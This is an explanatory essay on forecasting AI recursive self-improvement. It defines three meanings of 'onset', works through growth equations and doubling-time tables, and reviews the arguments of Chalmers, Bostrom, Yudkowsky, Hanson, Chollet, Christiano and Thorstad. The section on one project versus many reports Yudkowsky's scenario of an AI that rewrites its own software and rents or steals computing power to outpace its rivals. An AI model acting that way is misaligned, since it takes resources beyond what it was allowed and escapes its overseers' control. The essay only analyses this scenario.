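# Forecasting recursive self-improvement in AI: when it begins and what growth curve follows

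## What self-improving AI is and what a forecast must specify

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. The loop can be partial, with people still doing most of the work, or complete, with AI doing all of it. The idea is decades old, but it is now a practical matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them, and that those companies aim to automate the rest of their research.

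Researchers disagree about how this will affect the pace of AI progress. The loop might speed up progress for a while and then run out of easy gains, or it might leave progress permanently faster. It might also cause an *intelligence explosion*, by which Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Forecasts of these outcomes are hard to compare, partly because forecasters use the same words for different events.

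### How developers build a model, and where AI helps

To build a large AI model, developers first collect, clean and filter data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it on selected examples, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. They alternate this training with tests. Finally, they add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and carry out plans, and release the product.

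In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reduce this process to a few inputs: human researchers, data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and computing power, or compute. Compute is used to train the final model, to run experiments, and to run the AI systems that do research. Experiments take a surprisingly large share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a new method reaches the same level of capability with half the training compute.

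AI now contributes at most of these points. It writes and debugs code, generates synthetic training data, proposes ideas and runs experiments. People still choose most of the problems and judge the results.

A cycle of self-improvement might begin when engineers ask their current model to speed up the slow code used to train its successor. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the company trains the successor with the faster version. The same chips get through more training in the same number of weeks, so the successor is more capable than it otherwise would have been. The engineers then ask the successor to speed up the next slow piece of code.

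Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports results on a small version of this job. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as real training speed-ups, since they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. In live work, Claude took about two hours to trace a fault to one debugging setting after a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. This would normally take two to three days.

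These results show that the later models are much better helpers, but not how much of the improvement came from the earlier models' help rather than from more chips, data and people. A forecast of the loop depends on that unknown share. In their survey of self-improving systems, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the related point that a system can keep getting better at its tasks while its ability to produce further improvements stays the same.

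### Software loops and hardware loops

The loop can run through software or hardware. Chan and colleagues use "software" to cover data, algorithms, code and the way a company organises its research. Hardware means the quality and quantity of computing equipment. A better algorithm can run on existing chips almost as soon as someone has tested it. A better chip design can speed up the design of the next chip only after manufacturing and construction, which typically take years.

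The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time one trip round the loop takes its *generation time*. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts it at decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months for better pre-training, and seconds for better scaffolding. The very short loops have limited effect because each improves only a small part of what makes a system good at research. An agent that kept redesigning its scaffolding without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements.

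Even so, a loop that takes months is far faster than one that takes years or decades. This is one reason much recent research focuses on a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better algorithms, data and code produce all of the acceleration while the stock of hardware stays fixed. The other reason is that AI systems are rapidly getting better at making these software improvements.

### Growth rates and doubling times

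A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a given time. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year reaches 110 after one year and 121 after two. If the percentage stays the same, growth is exponential, and the quantity always takes the same time to double. At 10% a year, this doubling time is a little over seven years.

AI improves faster than that. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If the rate was constant, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold each year and doubled roughly every nine months.

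Progress is already rapid, so the main question is whether the doubling time changes. If it drops from nine months to five and stays there, growth is faster but still exponential. If it keeps getting shorter, growth is *super-exponential*. Chan and colleagues work through a case in which AI has taken over all the research, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. The first nine take about 17 months in total, compared with 40 months if the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months.

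Doubling time and generation time are easy to confuse. A loop that takes a month and doubles efficiency has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it, but the first loop's generation time is half as long.

### Good's explosion and three possible outcomes

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could improve on its own design. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Ord remarks that the argument implicitly relies on repetition, with each machine designing the next.

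"Unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues object that even fully automating research need not produce an explosion, because ideas may become harder to find or a scarce input may limit progress. Each machine might design a better one, but with a smaller improvement each time.

Whether self-improvement keeps accelerating progress depends on whether each round brings more progress than the last. Suppose an advance brings 8 units of progress, and each later round of improvement by the AI brings half as much as the one before. The rounds bring 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, and the total approaches 16. Without new outside investment, the gains fade. But AI companies also hire people and buy chips. If these bring a new advance of 8 units every year, the loop turns each one into 16, and progress settles at a steady pace, twice as fast as before. Now suppose each round brings a quarter more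 than the one before. The rounds bring 8, 10, 12.5 and 15.6 units, and progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds a researcher or a chip.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this dividing line as a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Gains compound from one development cycle to the next if it is above 1 and weaken if it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues find a closely related boundary in an economic model. If people and chips stay fixed in that model, growth is steady only at the exact point between fading and accelerating. For a loop below the boundary, steady progress depends on the supply of people and chips continuing to grow.

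Acceleration would also have to end at some point. Ord considers it plausible that the growth rate would rise while the loop got shorter, then level off at a very fast exponential once the loop could shrink no further, and that progress would finally plateau. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a much stricter condition than years of progress in months. A forecaster could reasonably give these two outcomes very different probabilities.

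### Three meanings of onset

The date when all this begins is no clearer than the word for it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found people using "RSI" for any feedback from AI to AI research, for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, and for fully autonomous improvement. Anthropic's usage is the last of these. A prediction that RSI will begin by 2028 therefore says very little until its author picks an event. There are three main candidates:

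- Onset (a): AI measurably speeds up AI research.
- Onset (b): AI does most or all of the research.
- Onset (c): AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of people and the amount of compute stayed fixed.

In onset (a), "speeds up" can refer to labour uplift or to the acceleration of AI progress as a whole. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI. The acceleration of overall progress is smaller, because progress also depends on compute and other inputs that faster workers do not supply. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's estimate implies a much larger gap between the two measures. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress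 has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration on its index of AI capabilities to April 2024. That roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, so the jump is weak evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development.

For onset (b), a forecaster has to specify how much of the research AI must do, and whether the test is what AI can do or what it is actually used for. AI might match human researchers at equal cost while companies still employ people because of slow adoption or regulation. OpenAI's targets illustrate the difference in degree. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI has announced that it met the intern goal, which Help Net Security's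 *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as carrying out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The March 2028 target, which is closer to onset (b), is still open.

Onset (c) is the hardest to observe. No company is likely to freeze its staff and chips to test for it, so researchers have to infer it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if each extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the increase at 9% for the period since early 2025, and they think the figure is rising.

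A 2024 prediction that self-improvement would begin by the end of 2026 thus has a good claim to be right about onset (a), at least in the sense of labour uplift, but is wrong about onset (b) and, on the available estimate, about onset (c).

The three onsets also need not occur in the order listed. AI could take over all the research, satisfying (b), and still meet such steep diminishing returns that (c) never follows. In Burtsev's model, (c) could also occur without (b), because the threshold depends on the feedback in the whole research system, including people, and need not fall at any particular level of AI capability. Laboratories that learn from each other's advances could cross it together when none would cross it alone. Because amplification is slow just above the threshold, it may at first look like ordinary progress, and an observer who waits for a visible jump would date (c) too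 late.

### The date and the curve

Published forecasts already address different questions, including two that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, participants estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of algorithms, would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong track records. These figures can all be reasonable, because Clark's concerns onset (b), in the sense of ability, while METR's concern how steep the curve becomes.

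A date also needs a statement of uncertainty, usually a probability interval. An 80% interval of 2028 to 2040 for onset (b) means that the forecaster gives an 80% chance to a date within those years, and 20% to an earlier date, a later one, or no onset at all. If the forecaster judges uncertainty well, about eight in ten such intervals will contain the true date. Measurements of present-day AI also have intervals. Epoch AI scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154 on its index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is nearly seven points wide, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are one point apart.

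A forecast must specify the date of onset, under a stated definition, and the shape of the growth curve afterwards. After onset (a) or (b), progress could fade, settle at a faster rate or keep accelerating. Onset (c) already includes acceleration, so a forecast only has to add how steep it will be and how long it will last. Someone who gives onset (b) a 50% chance by 2035, and acceleration a 40% chance if that happens, is giving the two together a 20% chance.

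## Whether an explosion is possible: the arguments for and against

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued for sixty years over Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and people on opposite sides are often disagreeing about different things. Some doubt that self-improvement could carry AI far beyond human ability. Others accept that it could, but dispute how fast it would happen, whether weaker systems would give warning, or whether one project would leave the rest behind. An answer to one of these questions leaves the others largely open. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, is a well-known critic of the idea that a single self-improving AI would leave everyone else behind, but he has also forecast that AI labour would make the world economy double in somewhere between a month and a year (cited in Yudkowsky 2013, *Intelligence Explosion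 Microeconomics*).

### Whether better minds make better designers

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into numbered premises, so that critics would have to say which one they rejected. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

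1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the proviso "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, resource shortages and decisions not to build such machines. He also defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. Even if the argument were sound, it would therefore not establish an intelligence explosion that compresses years of progress into months.

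The second premise depends on people reaching AI by a method they can easily improve. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce more intelligent children. Developers can improve machine learning by changing the algorithm and extending the training. Since they now build AI with machine learning, the premise is easier to accept than it was in 2010.

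The third premise is much harder to defend. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that skill at designing intelligent machines rises at least in proportion to intelligence. If every machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. But the gains might halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Even an endless series of successors would then never get more than about 21% above the starting point.

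Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability enabled Turing to design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024) raises two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, the example is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it cannot show that returns would persist over many generations. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer.

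These objections leave the thesis unsupported, though they do not refute it. Two years after the original paper, Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, called the thesis the key issue, said he had no knockdown argument for it, and regretted that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it. He also repeated a parody he had heard from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley. Suppose we could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. That includes teaching teachers, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect one. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and human brains can absorb only so much. Good's argument has the same form, so its form alone cannot establish its conclusion, which also depends on facts about AI design.

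Another objection is that "more intelligent" may not mean anything definite. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* disputes that all minds fall on one scale, since a very capable AI system may still fail at tasks that people find obvious. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* replies that intelligence, like strength, is a useful concept that groups correlated abilities, so one person can be stronger than another even if strength has no hidden essence.

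Chalmers avoids this dispute because his argument needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability. Whether other abilities, such as scientific judgement, would grow along with it is a separate question. This version is better for forecasting AI progress because companies can test skill at AI research more directly than they can test intelligence.

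### What evolution suggests about returns

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has written about self-improving AI since the 1990s, draws on human evolution for an argument with three premises. The first is that natural selection turned ape-like ancestors into humans without needing far more time for each new advance. The second is that engineers can plan ahead, so they should make the same kind of progress more easily than a blind process. The third is that an AI could use its gains to improve its own design, whereas the people who invented farming or computers could not use theirs to speed up their neurons. He concludes that a self-improving AI should grow much faster than human civilisation has, once it is good enough to get past the early obstacles.

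By Yudkowsky's figures, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each step had been ten times harder than the last, the second interval should have been far longer. Human brains also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though they use roughly a fifth of the body's energy. Yudkowsky infers that better-organised brains made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

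All this happened through a very inefficient process. A mutation that improves fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and if it does, it takes about 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals.

However, competition between early humans probably came to depend more and more on intelligence. Selection for intelligence would then have grown stronger, so the apparent acceleration would not show that improvements were getting easier. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks the record still fits steady returns much better than steeply diminishing ones.

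The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a better reply, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, develop technology or build up a culture, so simple changes might have made them much better at these things. Humans could have pulled so far ahead because evolution began to select for these abilities. AI companies have been trying for years to make their systems useful at research, so they are less likely to have missed such a large, easy gain.

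The evolutionary evidence also stops at the human level. Yudkowsky argues that nothing suggests difficulty rises suddenly just beyond that level, and that human brains, most of which cannot multiply two three-digit numbers, are far from the best possible design. His argument makes much higher intelligence plausible, but it does not show how much research each further step would take or how much of that research a machine could do alone.

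### Environments, bottlenecks and the "self"

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised for some problem and environment, as an octopus's is for living as an octopus. He also argued that what a mind achieves depends on its body, its tools and the culture around it, so improving the brain alone soon runs into limits elsewhere. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes him as saying that self-improving systems in practice tend to show "linear or sigmoidal improvement", where sigmoidal growth speeds up and then levels off.

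Chollet supported the point about specialisation with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky objects that the theorem gives worlds without any patterns the same weight as our world, which has many.

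The reply illustrates this with coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, can estimate the bias of any coin. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a chance of about two-thirds. A person is more general still, and would notice if a coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would only converge on a one-third chance of heads. In a world with patterns, some minds can solve a much wider range of problems than others. Unlike an octopus, for example, a human can work on the Moon.

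This is a good answer to the claim that general intelligence cannot exist, but the argument about bottlenecks does not depend on that claim. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but expects no explosion from it, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. In *The Singularity is not coming*, on his website, he uses science as the example, arguing that progress has been linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* replies that civilisation's growth has already become exponential. The two sides disagree partly because they use different measures, since a count of great discoveries and a measure of economic output can give very different curves for the same century.

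Even if science has progressed linearly, AI research need not, because its discoveries, unlike those in physics, can directly add researchers. A discovery that halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher lets a company run twice as many on the same chips. This feedback loop could still fade if the difficulty of new discoveries grew faster than the AI workforce, and Chollet's example does not show which would grow faster.

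In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) examines the dependence on an environment by asking what the "self" in self-improvement is. A self-improvement loop needs some signal of what counts as better. Much recent progress in coding and mathematics came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. There is no such automatic check for choosing a research question or realising that an approach has failed. A closed group of similar AI agents might then behave like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, amplifying what is already there until it turns into noise.

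As evidence, Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind human-written papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public. The agents had to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and the human researchers then graded the work. The agents could build the software they needed, but they did badly at almost everything else and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

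These results count against the claim that those agents could replace researchers. They are weaker evidence about a company's improvement loop, which is not closed because people choose many of the problems and experiments supply new information. Chan and colleagues add that AI research suits automatic feedback, because an agent can often make a change, run a test and see whether performance improved. Salvaggio's objection therefore applies mainly to onset (b), when AI does most or all of the research. It is also a reason to expect faster improvement in code than in the choice of research directions.

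### How fast it could go

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question of speed into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad sets it out:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. An explosion requires high optimisation power while recalcitrance stays low.

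Suppose outside designers supply one unit of effort and the AI adds effort equal to its own intelligence, *I*, which also starts at one. The formula becomes d*I*/d*t* = *c*(1 + *I*)/*R*, where *R* is recalcitrance and *c* is a constant. In Bostrom's fast case, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that *R* = 1/*I*. If the outside designers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, *c* is about 0.0385 per month. The formula then gives the figures Thorstad reports from Bostrom's model: intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and goes to infinity at 18.

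The result depends almost entirely on how recalcitrance behaves. All three cases below start at the same speed.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | First doubling | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15 months | About 2,150 years |

The time to the first doubling differs by a factor of two, and the time to a thousandfold gain differs by a factor of more than a thousand. Bostrom's formula is consistent with all of these outcomes.

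Bostrom based the fast case on the history of computing. Capacity had doubled about every 18 months, and he reasoned that if the effort behind it was roughly constant, each further unit of capacity must have been getting easier to add. Thorstad objects that chip makers needed much more research effort over time to keep up that pace. He also denies that intelligence rises in proportion to hardware capacity. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in Elo ratings, which measure players' strength.

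The point about constant effort is a serious problem for Bostrom's case. The evidence from Elo ratings is weaker because the scale is logarithmic by design. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so steady linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had noticed a similar difficulty in his own argument, which can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, even if both rank every mind in the same order. A claim that intelligence will "explode" or grow "only linearly" is therefore incomplete without a specified scale.

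More broadly, Thorstad doubts that acceleration would last long enough to produce the kind of explosion Chalmers and Bostrom describe, in which machines become perhaps hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Fast growth usually slows much earlier, as good ideas become harder to find and growth meets bottlenecks or physical limits. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed instead. Thorstad argues that good ideas would also become harder for AI systems to find, because easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. He concludes that the hypothesis deserves low confidence until its defenders produce much stronger evidence.

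That is a reasonable standard for such an extreme hypothesis. But a shorter burst could still compress several years of progress into months, and Thorstad himself accepts that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only modestly beyond current knowledge.

Chan and colleagues make a case for something closer to such a burst, based mainly on how much AI could increase the number of researchers. They estimate that if AI reached expert level and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. They also argue that with a tenth of today's researchers, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. This makes a large speedup from adding researchers plausible, but the gain could be smaller if other resources run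 short.

Speed also depends on how soon each gain feeds back. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the reaction had reached 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows that two loops with the same gain per round can run at very different speeds if their rounds take different amounts of time, though Yudkowsky does not claim that AI will behave like uranium.

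If the generation time keeps falling, modest assumptions produce an extreme result. Chalmers describes an old version of the argument in which chip speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are AI systems running on those chips. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. An infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. The time needed to build a chip factory would prevent this long before physical limits did.

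According to Chalmers, Hanson considers the argument's conclusion too weak to be interesting, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce enormous intelligence anyway. Chalmers replies that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in three centuries, which might match AI+ but would be nowhere near AI++. The disagreement is about the time allowed, which the claim that superintelligence is possible does not specify.

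The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that advances in AI will take effect quickly outside the laboratory. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes progress in AI methods from product development and from adoption, which depends on how quickly people and organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, partly because owners had to redesign them around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars, developers also have to gather real-world experience slowly.

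The main reply is that AI companies can avoid much of this delay by using their own models. A company can put a new model to work on AI research as soon as it trusts the model, without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. But Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology in general, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. AI software could therefore improve itself very quickly while the economy changes slowly, so the two need separate forecasts.

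### Whether there would be warning

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expects very rapid growth but not a sudden jump. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build a slightly less capable AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one. The earlier system would raise economic growth and military power almost as much as the later one, so the extremely capable AI would arrive in a world that its predecessors had already transformed.

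People often call Christiano's view a "slow takeoff", which is misleading because he expects large effects to begin earlier than they would if AI had little effect until a final breakthrough. He and Yudkowsky disagree about the shape of the curve before AI becomes extremely powerful.

Yudkowsky expects a self-improving system either to get stuck or to break through into fast growth, with only a narrow range between the two. Similarly, in the reactor, a tiny change in the multiplication factor separates a reaction that levels off from one that keeps growing. A slightly worse AI might then get stuck and achieve much less, in which case Christiano's premise would fail.

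Some developments since then favour the gradual view, because the precursors to more powerful AI have been highly visible. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI already far along in self-improvement becomes able to predict protein structures and uses this to build tiny machines. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system that did not improve itself, largely solved the prediction problem in 2020. AI systems also write most of the code at leading AI companies already, though they fall well short of replacing researchers.

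Christiano's argument gives good reason to expect useful weaker systems first, but those systems do not rule out a later jump. A company could go through years of partial automation, then remove the last task that only people could do, and progress might change quickly. The feedback could also cross a threshold in strength without anyone noticing, as in Burtsev's model, where growth just above the threshold looks ordinary. There is therefore much less reason to think that anyone could infer the date of onset (c) from the weaker systems.

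### One project or many

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these questions in a series of blog posts. Hanson broadly argued that progress comes from many small innovations spread across an economy. Each firm or research group contributes a little and borrows most of what it uses from others. AI systems would join this exchange, so growth might become very fast without any single system taking over. In Yudkowsky's later summary, Hanson believed that no single agent supplies more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and that human-level AI would not change that.

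Yudkowsky thought one AI could get far ahead of its rivals. In the scenario he describes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a system rewrites its own software, rents or steals more computing power, and reinvests each gain before its rivals can react. He also questioned how much competition human civilisation would offer, because most people are not scientists, and scientists spend much of their time on other things and pass on what they know slowly through speech and writing.

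The strength of each case depends on how easily knowledge spreads. Yudkowsky argues that even if knowledge produces more knowledge, the richest country does not keep pulling further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. A country such as China could grow quickly by importing what others had already discovered. Early humans, by contrast, kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees, which could not copy them. A self-improving AI might be in either position, depending on whether rivals can learn its improvements or the improvements work only within its own design. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* likewise finds that rapid self-improvement is not enough by itself to produce a single dominant project.

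Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and both double the efficiency of their AI once a year. The leader's systems are about 1.4 times as efficient. If both instead double efficiency every month and the gap stays at six months, the leader's systems are 64 times as efficient. But if the rival can copy each advance within a month, the leader's systems are never more than twice as efficient. A fixed lead in time gives a much larger advantage when growth is fast, which supports Yudkowsky, but quick copying removes most of that advantage, which supports Hanson.

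Part of the debate is out of date. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be computer copies of human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Christiano has since largely taken over the case for gradual change. Hanson's question about who supplies the innovations is still useful because it does not depend on how the AI works.

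### The numbers the arguments need

Each argument includes at least one quantity that its author left unspecified. Some of these quantities may be impossible to determine before an explosion begins, but naming them shows what evidence would change each side's view.

| Argument | Numbers it needs |
|---|---|
| Chalmers: gains in intelligence carry over to design | The gain in design ability from each gain in intelligence, and the number of generations over which it lasts |
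| Yudkowsky: thinking pays for more thinking | The improvement an AI gets from a given amount of its own research, and the time before it can reuse that improvement |
| Bostrom: effort outruns difficulty | The change in research effort needed for each further improvement |
| Hanson: progress is spread widely | The largest share of AI progress that one project supplies, and the time others need to copy it |
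| Chollet: new bottlenecks keep appearing | The slowdown each bottleneck causes, and the time needed to remove it |
| Thorstad: fast growth does not last | The level of capability at which AI progress would start to slow |
| Christiano: weaker systems come first | The gap in research ability between one system and the next, and the effect of the weaker one on progress |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: the outside world is slow | The share of AI progress that depends on outside experience, and the delay before new abilities come into wide use |
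| Salvaggio: loops need outside signals | How much training on checkable tasks improves open-ended research |

Chalmers says that the hypothesis deserves to be taken "very seriously", and Thorstad says that it deserves low confidence. Without numbers, these statements are hard to use in a forecast, because someone who gives an explosion a 10% chance could agree with both.

Forecasting a date also requires knowing when the process starts. Chalmers's deadlines for superintelligence begin once AI reaches the human level, which he places only somewhere within the coming centuries. Bostrom's 18 months begin once the system contributes substantially to its own design, and his formula gives no date for that. To narrow this down, a forecaster needs to know how good AI is at research now, how quickly it is improving, and what level would satisfy the chosen definition of onset. Yudkowsky puts the date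 of an explosion among the things that people would like to know but probably cannot. He thinks they can make more progress on the shape of the curve, and proposes that each side write down its assumptions as an explicit relation between effort and improvement, along with the historical observations that would prove it wrong.

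## Choosing an equation for the growth curve

To forecast the growth curve, a forecaster needs a rule that connects how good AI already is with how fast it is improving. Researchers usually write this rule as a differential equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Growth in AI technology can be modelled as d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*, where *A* is the level of the technology, usually its efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises. The constant *k* sets the pace, and the exponent *p* sets how strongly the speed responds to *A*. If *A* doubles, the speed stays the same at *p* = 0, doubles at *p* = 1 and quadruples at *p* = 2. The true value of *p* depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of discoveries slows it down.

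### Growth below, at and above an exponent of 1

At *p* = 1 the solution is an exponential, A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. At every other value it is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

When *p* is below 1, *A* rises forever, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. An exponent of 0 gives a straight line, and an exponent of ½ gives a curve that eventually rises as the square of time. When *p* is above 1, the factor (1−p) is negative, so the bracket shrinks as time passes. *A* is the bracket raised to a negative power, so it goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero. This happens at

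t* = 1/[(p−1)kA₀^(p−1)]

The curve is then a hyperbola, and t* is its finite-time singularity. Since kA₀^(p−1) is the initial growth rate, a forecaster who knows that rate and *p* can calculate t*.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so *p* is about 1.4. If that sequence never stopped, *A* would go to infinity after 18.75 months, less than two months after the ninth doubling.

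Suppose AI efficiency is now growing fast enough to double every nine months, roughly the pace that Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply. The equation then gives these results:

| *p* | First doubling | Thousandfold gain | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 months | About 1,080 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 10.8 months | 66 years | Never |
| 1 | 9 months | 7.5 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 8.7 months | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
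| 1.5 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 6.5 months | 13 months | 13 months |

Once the AI supplies most of the design effort, Bostrom's three cases behave like members of this family with exponents of 2, 1 and 0.

At *p* = 2, going from a thousandfold gain to an infinite one takes less than ten hours. No research process could do that, so the equation must stop describing reality before t*. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes otherwise. Some economists go further and reject all exponents above 1, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, objects that a simplified model can describe present and near-future growth well and then fail, as hyperbolic models of world population did around the 1970s. This seems right, so a forecaster can use a hyperbola for the next thousandfold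 gain without believing that the gain will ever become infinite.

### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

In an old argument, chip speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and goes to infinity at year four. This is a simplified version of a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so *p* is 2.

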